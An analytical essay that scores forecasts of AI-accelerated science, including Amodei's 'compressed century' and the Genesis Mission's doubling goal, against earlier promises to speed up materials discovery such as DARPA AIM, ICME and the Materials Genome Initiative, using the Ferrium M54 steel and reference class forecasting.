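# Calibrating forecasts of AI-accelerated science against past promises of faster materials discovery

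## How a new material gets from idea to product

Materials science is the study of how a substance's composition, internal structure and processing determine its properties. Researchers use it to develop new materials, such as a steel that survives more landings on an aircraft carrier or a battery electrode that holds more charge. They have traditionally relied on intuition and repeated experiment, which takes years, sometimes decades. Since about 2000, governments, companies and laboratories have promised that computing would make this work two, ten or even a hundred times faster. People now make similar promises about artificial intelligence and science in general. The older promises have had time to succeed or fail, so they can help us judge the newer ones, provided that everyone counts the years in the same way.

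### Four stages, and one steel

For a long time, there was no standard way to measure how long a new material takes to reach the market. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed one for the Materials Genome Initiative (MGI), the federal programme begun in 2011 to deploy new materials at least twice as fast. Two consultancies, Nexight Group and Energetics, developed it. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) divides the time to market into four stages and defines the events that start and end each one. The table lists these alongside the dates for one material, a steel with the trade name Ferrium M54.

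| Stage | Starts when | Ends when | Ferrium M54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Someone states the intent to find a new material for a given use | The team has identified a candidate composition or microstructure (the pattern of grains inside the material) | January to October 2007 |
| Development | The team makes laboratory samples of the candidates for testing | It settles on a composition and a way of making it to take to commercial scale | September 2007 to December 2009 |
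| Manufacturing | Trials at production scale begin | The production process and the product are final, and standards exist | January 2010 to April 2014 |
| Deployment | A commercial product is available | The complete product goes into its first commercial use | September 2014 to December 2015 |

The consultants first called the opening stage "discovery". They changed the name after studying M54 and a toughened glass, Gorilla Glass 3, because both teams had used existing knowledge to work towards a target and had not found their material by chance.

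M54 came from QuesTek Innovations, a small American company that designs alloys by computer. According to NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study*, the project began in January 2007, when QuesTek answered a US Navy call for a landing-gear steel that would be better and cheaper than those in use. The company listed the properties it needed, calculated which alloys might have them, and picked one composition at a design review. NIST says this stage took about eight months. QuesTek then melted and tested small batches in-house, and a contractor poured a 1,500-pound batch so that the team could work out the heat treatment.

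Manufacturing took more than four years. Latrobe, a specialist steelmaker, produced three 12-ton batches in vacuum furnaces, and other firms learned to forge, harden and machine the steel. By this time, Navy funding had moved the project from landing gear to the hook shank that the T-45 training jet uses to catch a cable on a carrier's deck. Three trial shanks were ready by April 2014. The Navy ordered 40 more that September, and QuesTek's partners finished the first set in December 2015. The new shanks lasted more than twice as long as the old ones in rig tests. The project took nine years from the first proposal to the finished parts, which NIST regards as fast for a part whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

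### Making, measuring, scaling up, qualifying

Four kinds of physical work fill most of those nine years. The first is synthesis, or making the material rather than predicting it. Steel is melted and cast, while a ceramic may be made by mixing powders and baking them. How a material is made can matter as much as its composition. In 1909 William Coolidge of General Electric made tungsten wire that bent without breaking, and lamp filaments lasted longer when he used one particular type of clay crucible. Researchers did not discover until the 1960s and 1970s that this was because potassium had leached out of the clay and into the metal. A National Research Council committee describes this case in *Materials Development and Commercialization Process*.

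Characterization is the measurement of a synthesized material's composition, structure and properties. A laboratory might check an alloy's chemistry, photograph its grains under a microscope and pull a bar of it until it snaps. The team usually returns to synthesis after seeing the results. *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), the National Science and Technology Council white paper that launched the MGI, attributed the long wait for new materials partly to these repeated rounds of experiment and measurement.

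Scale-up takes a material from grams in a laboratory to reliable production in a factory. In *Getting materials out of the lab* (Works in Progress, 2024), Reinhardt describes this as a millionfold increase in output, from less than a gram a day to more than a tonne. A laboratory experiment can succeed if a small fraction of the samples have the desired property, but a factory needs nearly all of its output to have it, using standard equipment and at a price someone will pay. Scale-up also exposes problems that no one notices in a test tube, such as the toxic by-products that some battery materials give off at a few parts per million.

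Qualification is the testing and paperwork by which a customer or regulator accepts a material for a given use. A military aircraft needs far more of it than a fence post does. For M54, the main hurdle was getting into an aerospace handbook of design values, the strengths that an engineer may safely assume. The strictest of these, the "A-basis" value, is a strength that at least 99% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence, and supporting it takes data from ten production lots. M54 was accepted into the handbook in December 2013 (CINDAS, 2017), about six years after QuesTek settled on the composition.

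### What computers contribute

Density functional theory (DFT) is the most fundamental of the computer methods. It uses approximate quantum mechanics to calculate a material's energy and properties from its atoms. The exact equation for a solid describes all its electrons together, and it quickly becomes impossible to solve as their number grows. In the 1960s the physicist Walter Kohn and his colleagues proved that the lowest energy depends only on the density of electrons at each point in space, which is a far simpler quantity. The user supplies the types and positions of the atoms. The program starts with an estimated density, calculates how electrons would arrange themselves in the electric field it creates, and repeats the calculation with the new density until the density stops changing. If the resulting energy is lower than that of every competing mixture of the same elements, the compound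 should be stable, at least at absolute zero.

One term in the calculation, which covers the way electrons avoid each other, has no known exact form, so every DFT result carries some error. DFT is also limited by computing time, which rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. A routine calculation handles a few hundred atoms at most, while a single grain of steel contains trillions.

Alloy designers therefore rely more on CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams". A phase is a region of uniform structure, such as one crystal form of iron, and most alloys contain several. A CALPHAD database holds a formula for the free energy *G* of each phase as a function of temperature *T* and composition *x*, which specialists have fitted to measurements. For a given recipe the program finds the amounts *n* and compositions of the phases that make the total

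*G*(total) = *n*₁*G*₁(*T*, *x*₁) + *n*₂*G*₂(*T*, *x*₂) + …

as small as possible while keeping the quantity of each element fixed. The answer tells the designer which phases should form at each temperature. Formulas fitted to systems of two or three elements also combine into fair estimates for alloys of ten, so an engineer can see on a screen what a little more cobalt would do. QuesTek had proprietary databases to feed its models, and NIST counts these among the main reasons why the design of M54 went quickly.

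Screening applies such calculations to many candidates and discards the poor ones before anyone makes them. James Warren, who directs NIST's Materials Genome Program, told the ACerS Bulletin (2021), a ceramics magazine, that the battery company QuantumScape works this way, predicting materials by computer and then experimenting on a much smaller number of compounds. A screen filters only for what it calculates, typically stability and a property or two. It seldom calculates whether a factory could make the material cheaply.

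Machine learning speeds up screening by replacing slow DFT calculations with a model's predictions. Researchers run DFT on a large set of atomic arrangements and train the model to predict the energies and forces. The model can be thousands of times faster than DFT, so researchers can search millions of candidates or simulate far more atoms. However, it reproduces DFT's errors and becomes less reliable as candidates differ more from its training examples.

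None of these methods can yet model a finished part starting from its atoms. Warren, asked whether anyone would ever calculate a turbine blade from first principles, answered "no, never", but conceded that AI might prove him wrong. Computers do help in the later stages in more modest ways. QuesTek used a statistical model and data from only three production batches to predict the handbook values for M54 steel. Based on that forecast, the Navy agreed to pay for trial hook shanks before the steel was accepted into the handbook.

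### Where "10 to 20 years" comes from

People in the field commonly say that a new material takes 10 to 20 years to reach the market. The best-known version is in the MGI white paper, where the National Science and Technology Council wrote of "about 10 to 20 years from initial research to first use". The white paper also quoted a 2008 National Research Council report, on building computer models of materials into engineering design, which gave the same range for the development cycle at the time. The white paper's own example was the lithium-ion battery, which it said took 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide adoption in the late 1990s. Wide adoption is a later end point than first use, since Sony was already selling these batteries in 1991.

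The number is older than the MGI. In 1995, *Bringing New Materials to Market*, by the metallurgist Thomas Eagar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the time from a material's discovery to large-scale production at 20 years. A few years later, Eagar spoke at a forum in the same session as Arden Bement of Purdue University, who spoke on the timeline of materials development. The forum's record, the National Academies' *Setting the Scene*, gives 15 to 20 years from invention to widespread adoption, compared with 2 to 5 for a consumer product. Eagar also supervised Musso's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Beating the System*, which refers to a "20-year barrier". Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from a small circle of people repeating a sensible rule of thumb rather than from independent measurements.

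Musso dated when each of the seven best-selling families of plastic entered its largest uses, 34 in all. On average, a plastic entered such a use 8.5 years after it first went on sale, but the gap ranged from 0 to 27 years, and about a third of the cases fell between one and three. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one case. Musso's count also cannot refute the 20-year figure, because it leaves out the years before the first sale and he deliberately chose only successful plastics.

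Other estimates vary widely depending on their start and end points. Reinhardt suggests 40 to 50 years from invention to high-impact use. On his dates, carbon fibre took from 1958 to 2009, when the first airliner built mostly of it flew. The lithium-ion battery took from 1965 to the mid-2000s, or about 40 years, which is twice the White House figure for the same battery. The timeline for M54 steel also depends on the end point, though the differences are smaller. NIST describes the steel as first commercialized after four years and formally qualified after seven, with finished parts after nine. A company announcement on the trade site Airframer claims a "fully-qualified, commercially-available alloy in just six years" and compares this with a norm of 10 to 20 years.

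Development time also depends on how new the material is. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Fifty Years of Materials Science* (2015), Robert Schafrik, formerly head of materials engineering at General Electric's aviation business, said that a whole new class of material takes 20 to 30 years or more to go from concept to use. He said a new turbine-blade alloy within a familiar class normally takes at least six years, though one recent alloy was approved for flight within two years of the programme's start. Development can also be quick when there is already a product to use the material in. Neodymium magnets, for example, were discovered in 1984 and in commercial production by 1986.

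All these counts depend on development following a line with a beginning and an end, and the National Academies committee doubted that it does for the typical material. Case histories start from a success and trace it backwards, which makes the path look more logical than it was. Pratt & Whitney had single-crystal turbine blades by the end of the 1960s, but a related type of blade failed a military test, and the single-crystal version did not reach the market until 1982. Air Force researchers spent years working on titanium aluminide parts made from powder, then switched to casting after an industry executive told them that titanium producers were not equipped to use powder. In the committee's scheme, the stage between proving a concept and deciding to put it into a product can last 20 years, though a lucky material can skip it.

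NIST's consultants disagreed, arguing that real cases are closer to linear. They are probably right about projects like the two they looked at, each of which had a customer's specification from the outset. For counting purposes, their framework treats the stages as strictly sequential even where they overlap, which seems a reasonable simplification if it makes it possible to compare projects. The first date in the table may not exist for a discovery that has no use yet. The 10-to-20-year figure is best treated as a rough range for demanding materials, and it is a poor baseline for any project whose timeline is measured only to first sale.

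### Three kinds of speedup

A speedup is the old time divided by the new time for reaching the same result, so a speedup of 2 means half the time. Claims in this field concern three kinds of speedup. Task speedup applies to one operation, such as a calculation or an experiment. Stage speedup applies to a whole stage, such as design. End-to-end speedup covers everything from the stated intent to the first commercial use.

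Suppose one of the eight months QuesTek spent on design had gone on a calculation, and a new program did it 100 times faster (the task speedup). Design would shrink from 8 months to about 7, a stage speedup of 1.14, and the whole project from 108 months to about 107, an end-to-end speedup of 1.01. Even if design had taken no time, the end-to-end speedup would have been only 1.08. The M54 example somewhat overstates the later stages' share of the total, because QuesTek was already designing by computer, and a team working by trial and error would have had more design time to save.

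End-to-end speedup also matters for forecasts of takeoff speed, which is how fast AI and its effects grow once AI does much of the research that improves technology, including AI itself. Changes that would take decades in a slow takeoff would take months or a few years in a fast one.

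## Stating the forecast and choosing past promises to compare

Calibrating a forecast means adjusting it based on how similar forecasts turned out. This first requires restating the forecast so that it could turn out wrong, and deciding which past promises are similar enough to count. A loose choice in either step can determine the result before any comparison is made.

### What a forecast has to name

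A forecast of faster science needs five parts before anyone can score it: the output that will arrive sooner, a baseline for how long it would have taken without the new tool, start and end points for the clock, a speedup factor, and a date on which to check. A forecast about aircraft steels might read, "Steels that a customer first asks for in 2027 will reach their first commercial use within four and a half years, half the time Ferrium M54 took, and anyone can check in the middle of 2032." This forecast may well be wrong, and one steel is a weak baseline, but it is specific enough to score in 2032.

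The choice of output also determines what the factor multiplies. Promises about materials are mostly about how long one material takes, while forecasts about AI are mostly about how much progress is made in a given period. A company that ran 20 nine-year projects at once instead of 10 would double its output without finishing any of them sooner.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That range implies a speedup of between 5 times (50 years in 10) and 20 times (100 years in 5). Amodei himself estimates that AI could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold.

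He reasons that about one discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. He concludes that AI, by adding more and better researchers, should speed up such discoveries.

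Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would speed up progress by a factor of at least 100, but the second leaves only a year for experiments that must be done in sequence, and cells and animals grow at their own pace. So his limit applies to how long a sequence of experiments takes, and much less to how many sequences can run in parallel.

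His forecast period starts when "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do weeks of work unaided, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, in which case the forecast period would end between 2031 and 2036.

Amodei has since restated the forecast several times. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two, so in his view the forecast period had not yet begun. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock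 market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes the remark, along with medical experts who see no chance of a complete cure in that time because trials take so long. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, also called the timeline impossible, according to Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026).

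The November version is easier to score than the original, since it names diseases and its decade runs from the day Amodei spoke. It is also much bolder. In the essay, he expected some rare cancers to persist, and he promised prevention of Alzheimer's but not reversal of the damage in people who already have it. The timing is also tight. Amodei says a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, so at that pace all the cures would have to enter it by about 2029. He expects them to move faster, because trials can be short when a drug works very well. Regulators approved the first mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he assumes about a year per drug in the essay, which is itself a forecast that this stage will become seven or eight times faster.

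### A century in a decade, and a doubling

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, forecast a hundred years of technological progress in ten, across all fields. Their baseline is the technology the world would have by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the rate of the last century. They call this outcome "more likely than not", which makes the forecast easier to score because it commits them to a probability above one half. The ten years start when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that human researchers do, which they expect within two decades and perhaps within one. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, adds that the acceleration may begin before 2030.

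The factor of ten is an average. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century of progress could happen even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments moved fast enough. If those fields account for a fifth of all progress and the rest continue at today's pace, the faster fields would have to move 46 times faster than they do now. The forecast could therefore come true without new alloys reaching aircraft any sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect faster progress in materials than that, and they list materials among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical experiments.

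The US government's forecast is the most modest. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, in November 2025. It aims to double "the productivity and impact of U.S. science and engineering" in ten years, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution*. By June 2026 the mission's director, Darío Gil, was applying the doubling to all US research and development, on which the country spends a trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

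Officials have also claimed much larger speedups for the same programme. The Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) mentions the doubling in the same sentence as "compressing timelines for critical discoveries from years to months". Going from three years to three months is a speedup of 12. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of going from years to "days or even hours", in remarks quoted by Scientific American at the launch. Going from one year to one day would be a speedup of 365, and from one year to one hour nearly 9,000. These statements can all be true if a few discoveries speed up enormously and most research hardly changes, but a scorer has to know which one the government means to be held to.

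Companies tend to name a goal without saying how much faster AI will help them reach it. Former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced Periodic Labs in September 2025, with $300 million, to build AI scientists and look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Lila Sciences, which came out of the biotechnology investor Flagship Pioneering earlier that year, aims to build "scientific superintelligence" that works through automated laboratories. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted in November 2026 that AI would make significant strides in biology and health within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot. A new superconductor would be easier to recognise than a significant stride, but neither goal is a claim about speedup until someone says how long it would have taken without AI.

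### Two forecasts rewritten

The table sets out Amodei's original forecast and the Genesis Mission's aim in the five parts.

| Part | Amodei's essay | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Progress in biology and medicine | Productivity and impact of American science and engineering |
| Baseline | What human biologists would achieve without powerful AI | Not stated; presumably the level in 2025 |
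| Start and end points | From the arrival of powerful AI until 50 to 100 years' worth of progress exists | From the launch until output has doubled, on a measure not stated |
| Factor | 5 to 20, with 10 in the middle | 2 |
| Date | 5 to 10 years after the start | November 2035 |

In its weakest form, Amodei's forecast reads: "Ten years after the first AI that meets the definition, biology and medicine will have advanced at least as far as human biologists would have taken them in 50 years." This is hard to check against its baseline because nobody will ever observe what biologists would have done by 2080 without AI, and the essay gives no unit for measuring progress.

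The essay does list expected results, some of which can stand in for a unit. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that AI could bring reductions of 95% or more. At a steady 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century and take about 148 years to fall by 95%. The cancer forecast therefore requires a speedup of about 15 times even if it takes the full ten years, which is more than the headline forecast requires. Another item, a doubling of the human lifespan, can't be used for scoring because, as Amodei concedes in a footnote, nobody could confirm it within the period.

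It is also unclear who decides when powerful AI has arrived. A critic could choose an early date and say the forecast had missed its deadline, while a supporter could keep saying that powerful AI had not arrived yet. The sensible remedy is to agree on a test for its arrival before anyone knows whether the forecast came true.

The Genesis aim might be rewritten as "In November 2035, a dollar of American research and development will produce twice as much as it did in November 2025." This doesn't specify what output to measure, and neither does the Department of Energy's website for the mission, *Genesis Mission*, which repeats the goal. Counting papers, patents, approved drugs or economic growth would give different answers. Since productivity is output divided by cost, it could also double even if every project took as long as before.

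The baseline matters even more here than the measure. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that the productivity of American research has been halving about every 13 years, because each further advance takes more researchers. If that continued, productivity in 2035 would be 59% of its 2025 level without any help from AI. To double the 2025 level, AI would have to make research 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be. A doubling relative to the falling trend would leave productivity only 17% above its 2025 level, but officials could describe either result as success.

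Reports on the first year mostly describe what has gone into the Genesis Mission. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists nearly 300 projects. These figures fairly describe a first year, but they don't measure whether research has become more productive. In *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, asks the department to choose challenges with quantifiable outcomes and Congress to insist on concrete goals. The president's order did set one goal that anyone could check. Scientific American reported that it gave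 the department 270 days to show that its plan could make progress on at least one challenge.

### Reference class forecasting

Once the forecast is stated so that it can be proved wrong, the next step is to find out how often similar forecasts failed. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) shows the value of this with the example of a team in Israel, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a school course on judgement and decision making. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable groups had taken. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team finished eight years later, and the expert had given an optimistic estimate himself despite knowing how other groups had done.

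Kahneman and Lovallo call it the inside view when a forecaster starts from the plan and adds up the steps. With the outside view, the forecaster ignores the plan's details and looks at the outcomes of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to inform the forecast. Inside-view estimates tend to be too short because a plan contains the steps people have thought of, and most delays come from things they haven't.

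The outside view does not require a forecaster to throw away everything particular about the case. Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, correct the forecaster's own estimate like this:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the results. Suppose a film studio expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films earn $40 million on average, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 40 + 0.6 × 55, or $73 million. If the studio's past estimates had no correlation with earnings, *r* would be zero and the corrected estimate would be $40 million. For promises of faster science, nobody has enough scored cases to calculate *r* with any confidence, but the formula shows that a forecaster needs both the average result of past promises and some sign of whether bolder promises led to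 better results than cautious ones.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a routine for governments. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had a base estimate of £255 million. In a class of 46 earlier rail projects, half had overrun by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%, so a budget with an 80% chance of being enough came to £400 million. The city eventually opened a single line made from parts of two planned ones, at a cost of more than £770 million. That was far more than any of the estimates, but they were for a different line, so the final cost is not a clean test of the forecast.

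Flyvbjerg adds deliberate distortion as a second cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman's textbook writers fooled themselves, but the promoters of a railway may give a low estimate on purpose because it wins approval. Promises of faster science are open to the same suspicion. Gil told Wilkinson that he was pressing Congress for more money, and Amodei made his November prediction to people deciding whether to buy shares. Either of them may still be right, but their forecasts are best compared with other promises made by people seeking money, rather than with estimates from engineers who already had it.

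### Which promises to count

Four rules seem reasonable for choosing past promises about materials discovery. The promise must state by what factor discovery would speed up, because "much faster" is too vague to be proven wrong. A dated record of its original wording must survive. The speedup must come from computing or automation, which excludes programmes that hoped to save time by cutting paperwork. Enough time must also have passed to judge whether the promise was kept.

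The last rule needs care because most of the promises have no deadline. One workable test is to divide the baseline time by the promised speedup. If a material normally takes 10 to 20 years and a programme promises to halve that, its first materials should arrive after 5 to 10 years. A tenfold promise should show results after one or two. Bigger promises therefore fall due sooner, though a fair scorer would allow some years for building the tools. If a promise has a deadline, that deadline applies instead. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in 2023 that the company wanted to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. This is a tenfold promise in almost the same form as Amodei's, but it does not fall due until 2048.

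A reference class made up of famous disappointments, such as flying cars and fusion power, shows only which failures people remember, so it can't support the conclusion that bold promises always fail. The opposite mistake is more common in materials science, where the detailed histories start from products that reached the market, including Ferrium M54 and all of Musso's plastics. A class of successes gives a fair idea of how long success takes but not how often it happens. In Kahneman's example, it would have left out the 40% of groups that never finished.

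Wording also changes over time, as it did in Amodei's forecast between 2024 and 2026. McKenzie (2025) quoted the Genesis Mission's doubling goal from the department's press release the day after the president signed the order, but in November 2026 Wilkinson wrote that the mission's goals had expanded over the year to include it. This error is harmless, but it appeared within a year, and a promise from 2001 has had much longer to change in the retelling. A programme can also lower its target after the event, or a critic can raise it. Scoring the earliest text avoids both problems.

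The hardest problem is that every forecast belongs to many classes. Someone who expects little from AI can group it with earlier computer tools for science, while someone who expects a great deal can group it with the Industrial Revolution, or with chess, where machines went from poor to unbeatable. In his 2024 essay, Amodei grants that mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on biology for 30 years without the transformation they hoped for. But he denies that we can learn much from this, because the earlier tools only analysed data, and he is talking about AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing and running the experiments.

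If he is right, the materials record is a poor guide to how fast the thinking will go, but still a fairly good guide to the rest of the work, such as pouring and testing steel. There is no neutral way to choose a single correct reference class. A forecaster can, however, set the rules for comparison before looking at the outcomes, then check whether the answer holds for a different class, such as drugs or aircraft design.

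### The promises that qualify

Six promises meet the rules. The earliest came from Symyx, a Californian company that made and tested hundreds of tiny samples at a time. Around 2000, it advertised results a hundred or more times faster than traditional research. In about 2001, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme called Accelerated Insertion of Materials to halve the time it takes to get a new material into an aircraft or engine. The Materials Genome Initiative followed in 2011.

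The tenfold promises are more recent. In 2018 Mission Innovation, an alliance of governments that fund clean energy research, called for "materials acceleration platforms", which would combine AI with robotic laboratories and cut development time from as much as 20 years to one or two. BIG-MAP, a European battery project, promised in 2020 that within five to ten years it would be finding new battery materials five to ten times faster. The Acceleration Consortium at the University of Toronto began in 2021, aiming to cut the time and cost of developing a material from 20 years and $100 million to as little as one year and $1 million.

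The class contains only six promises, and they are not fully independent. For example, the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik helped lead the Mission Innovation work and then became director of the Toronto consortium. The promises also cover different stages of bringing a material to market, so the table lists what each was supposed to speed up.

| Promise | Year | Promised factor | What would get faster | Deadline |
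|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symyx | About 2000 | 100 or more | Making and screening samples | None; advertised as already true |
| Accelerated Insertion of Materials | About 2001 | 2 | Getting a material into an aircraft or engine | The programme's own term |
| Materials Genome Initiative | 2011 | At least 2 | Everything from discovery to deployment | None |
| Materials acceleration platforms | 2018 | About 10 | Discovery and development of clean energy materials | None |
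| BIG-MAP | 2020 | 5 to 10 | Discovery of battery materials | 2025 to 2030 |
| Acceleration Consortium | 2021 | Up to 20 | Bringing a material to market | None |

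## Scoring the programmes that promised to halve development time

Two of the six promises were to halve development time: DARPA's Accelerated Insertion of Materials (AIM) made one in about 2001, and the MGI made the other in 2011. A 2008 National Research Council report named the idea behind both programmes and made a business case for it. The other four promises were more ambitious, so these two should be the easiest to keep. If development normally takes 10 to 20 years, AIM should have shown results by 2011 at the latest, and the MGI by 2021.

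### DARPA's engine materials

In the 1990s, engineers linked their computer programs for stress, heat and airflow, and cut the time needed to develop a jet engine from about six years to less than two. New materials still took 8 to 20 years to develop, so designers chose from a fixed list of existing ones. The National Academies' *Case Studies and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of the 2008 report, describes how this mismatch led materials engineers to want similar tools.

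DARPA hoped AIM would cut the time for developing aircraft-engine materials and processes by up to 50%, according to Whitis, Maffeo and colleagues, who worked on the programme at General Electric (GE). This is a lenient target, since a saving of 10% is also "up to 50%". GE's team built a chain of models that simulated how a metal part is made, then predicted the metal's internal structure and, from that, its strength. Another tool let designers adjust the material's properties to suit the part.

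Pratt & Whitney, a rival engine maker, worked on turbine disks, the heavy spinning hubs that hold the blades. It wanted lighter disks that could spin faster before bursting, and it gained most when the software adjusted the disk's shape and the manufacturing process together. The models needed the sizes of the tiny particles that strengthen the alloy. Although the alloy had been in service for many years, no usable data on those sizes existed, so the team had to go back and measure them.

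The reported results concern money and testing rather than development time. Pratt & Whitney estimated that test costs could fall sixfold, and projected that lighter disks would save about $200 million over the life of a typical fleet. The committee listed a "potential" 50% cut in development time from AIM, which is DARPA's original target with a different qualifier. Jack Schirra, a Pratt & Whitney employee who sat on the committee, was one source for the company's figures. *Key Accomplishments of the P&W DARPA AIM Program* (Schirra, 2007) lists new capabilities, such as bringing materials into the analytical design process, but no time saved.

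Pratt & Whitney needed another $20 million to add the missing models and projected a return of about 10 to 1. Yet by 2008 it still did not have the money to extend the approach to its other materials. The National Research Council's *Materials Development* (2011) suggests why. Defence Department rules had come to favour proven technology, and engine designers had become wary of new materials, so a faster way to develop them was worth little to those designers.

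AIM therefore produced working models but no measured halving of development time. QuesTek later used a statistical method from AIM to predict the handbook values for M54 steel.

### The 2008 case for ICME

The National Research Council's committee called the approach Integrated Computational Materials Engineering (ICME). Engineers who use it link models of a material's processing, structure and properties so that they can design the material together with the part it is for. The committee made its boldest promise in the National Academies' *A Vision for Integrated Computational Materials Engineering*: ICME could shorten development from 10–20 years to two or three "in the best scenarios", a 3- to 10-fold speedup. This promise is nearly impossible to refute, because a single material developed that fast would bear it out, however many others took longer.

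Companies that had tried ICME reported much smaller gains. The committee put the typical cut in product development time at 15 to 25%, a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times. It added that these figures came from the companies themselves and that it could not check them.

The best-documented case came from Ford, which modelled how molten aluminium fills a mould, cools and hardens, and used the results to predict where an engine block would be weak. About 25 people worked on the models for five years at a cost of $15 million. Ford said that new cylinder heads and blocks then took 15 to 25% less time to develop, and that it had avoided up to $100 million in costs. The result is good evidence that the models were useful, but because Ford was developing new parts rather than new materials, it is little help in estimating how long a new alloy takes to reach its first customer.

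Ford's experience gives some reason to expect more later. Its second set of models, for an alloy used in diesel engines, took less than half as long to build as the first and cost 10 to 20% as much. Much of the first effort had gone into experiments. In several of the case studies, too, laboratory work to calibrate and check the computer tools made up 50 to 80% of the cost of building them.

The committee found a clear return on investment, but also wrote that ICME as a discipline "does not yet truly exist" and that it was contributing to industry "only peripherally". It called for a coordinated federal programme, suggested $10 million to $40 million for each major engineering problem, and set out milestones that would let ICME fulfil its promise by 2020. In 2011 John Allison, one of the engineers behind Ford's models, wrote in *Integrated Computational Materials Engineering (ICME)* that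 the approach had substantially improved the efficiency of developing new components, whereas it "promises" to do so for new materials.

### A halving with no starting point

President Obama announced the MGI in June 2011 to help businesses "discover, develop, and deploy new materials twice as fast". The initiative was close to the coordinated programme the committee had asked for. Federal agencies invested more than $500 million in its first five years, according to NIST's *The First Five Years of the Materials Genome Initiative* (2016).

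Much of this paid for data, software and people. By 2016 the Materials Project, a public database based in Berkeley, covered more than 66,000 crystalline compounds and had over 20,000 users. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had awarded 258 grants to teams at 80 institutions. Some tasks also became far quicker. Researchers in Santa Barbara, working with GE and others, built a microscope that could map defects in three dimensions in a couple of days instead of six to nine months, which made that task about 100 times faster. Another team searched 27,000 compounds for non-toxic solar-cell materials, made six of them and found two that looked promising.

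None of this shows whether materials reached the market sooner, because nobody had measured how long they took in 2011. The MGI's managers first called for such measurements in a December 2014 strategic plan. When NIST published its four-stage framework just over a year later, it conceded that the goal was "difficult to measure without first knowing the timeline" for current materials.

NIST's consultants also criticised the diagram of materials development in the MGI's founding white paper. The diagram cited no source for its seven stages and put certification before manufacturing, although most certification requires a stable manufacturing process. The government had promised to halve the duration of a process it had not measured or reliably described. The consultants' two case studies, of a steel and a glass, are not enough to establish an average development time across metals, plastics,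 glasses and semiconductors.

The goal is to deploy materials at least twice as fast "as possible today", and officials have repeated that phrase for more than a decade. Taken literally, the target in 2023 was half the time a material took that year. A fair score would use 2011 as the baseline, but the measurement for that year is missing, so the central promise can't be scored directly. The research institute RTI estimated in 2018 that better infrastructure would cut the time from 10.2 years to 6.6, which is less than a halving.

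The most thorough outside review, *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023), covers only the NSF's part, a grant programme called Designing Materials to Revolutionize and Engineer Our Future. A National Academies committee of 19 spent 15 months on the review. It credited the programme with groundbreaking research and with changing how universities teach and practise materials science, and put the cumulative investment by all agencies at more than $1 billion. It described deployment in half the time as an "ultimate goal" that the programme should position itself to reach, but its key findings don't include how long a material now takes to deploy.

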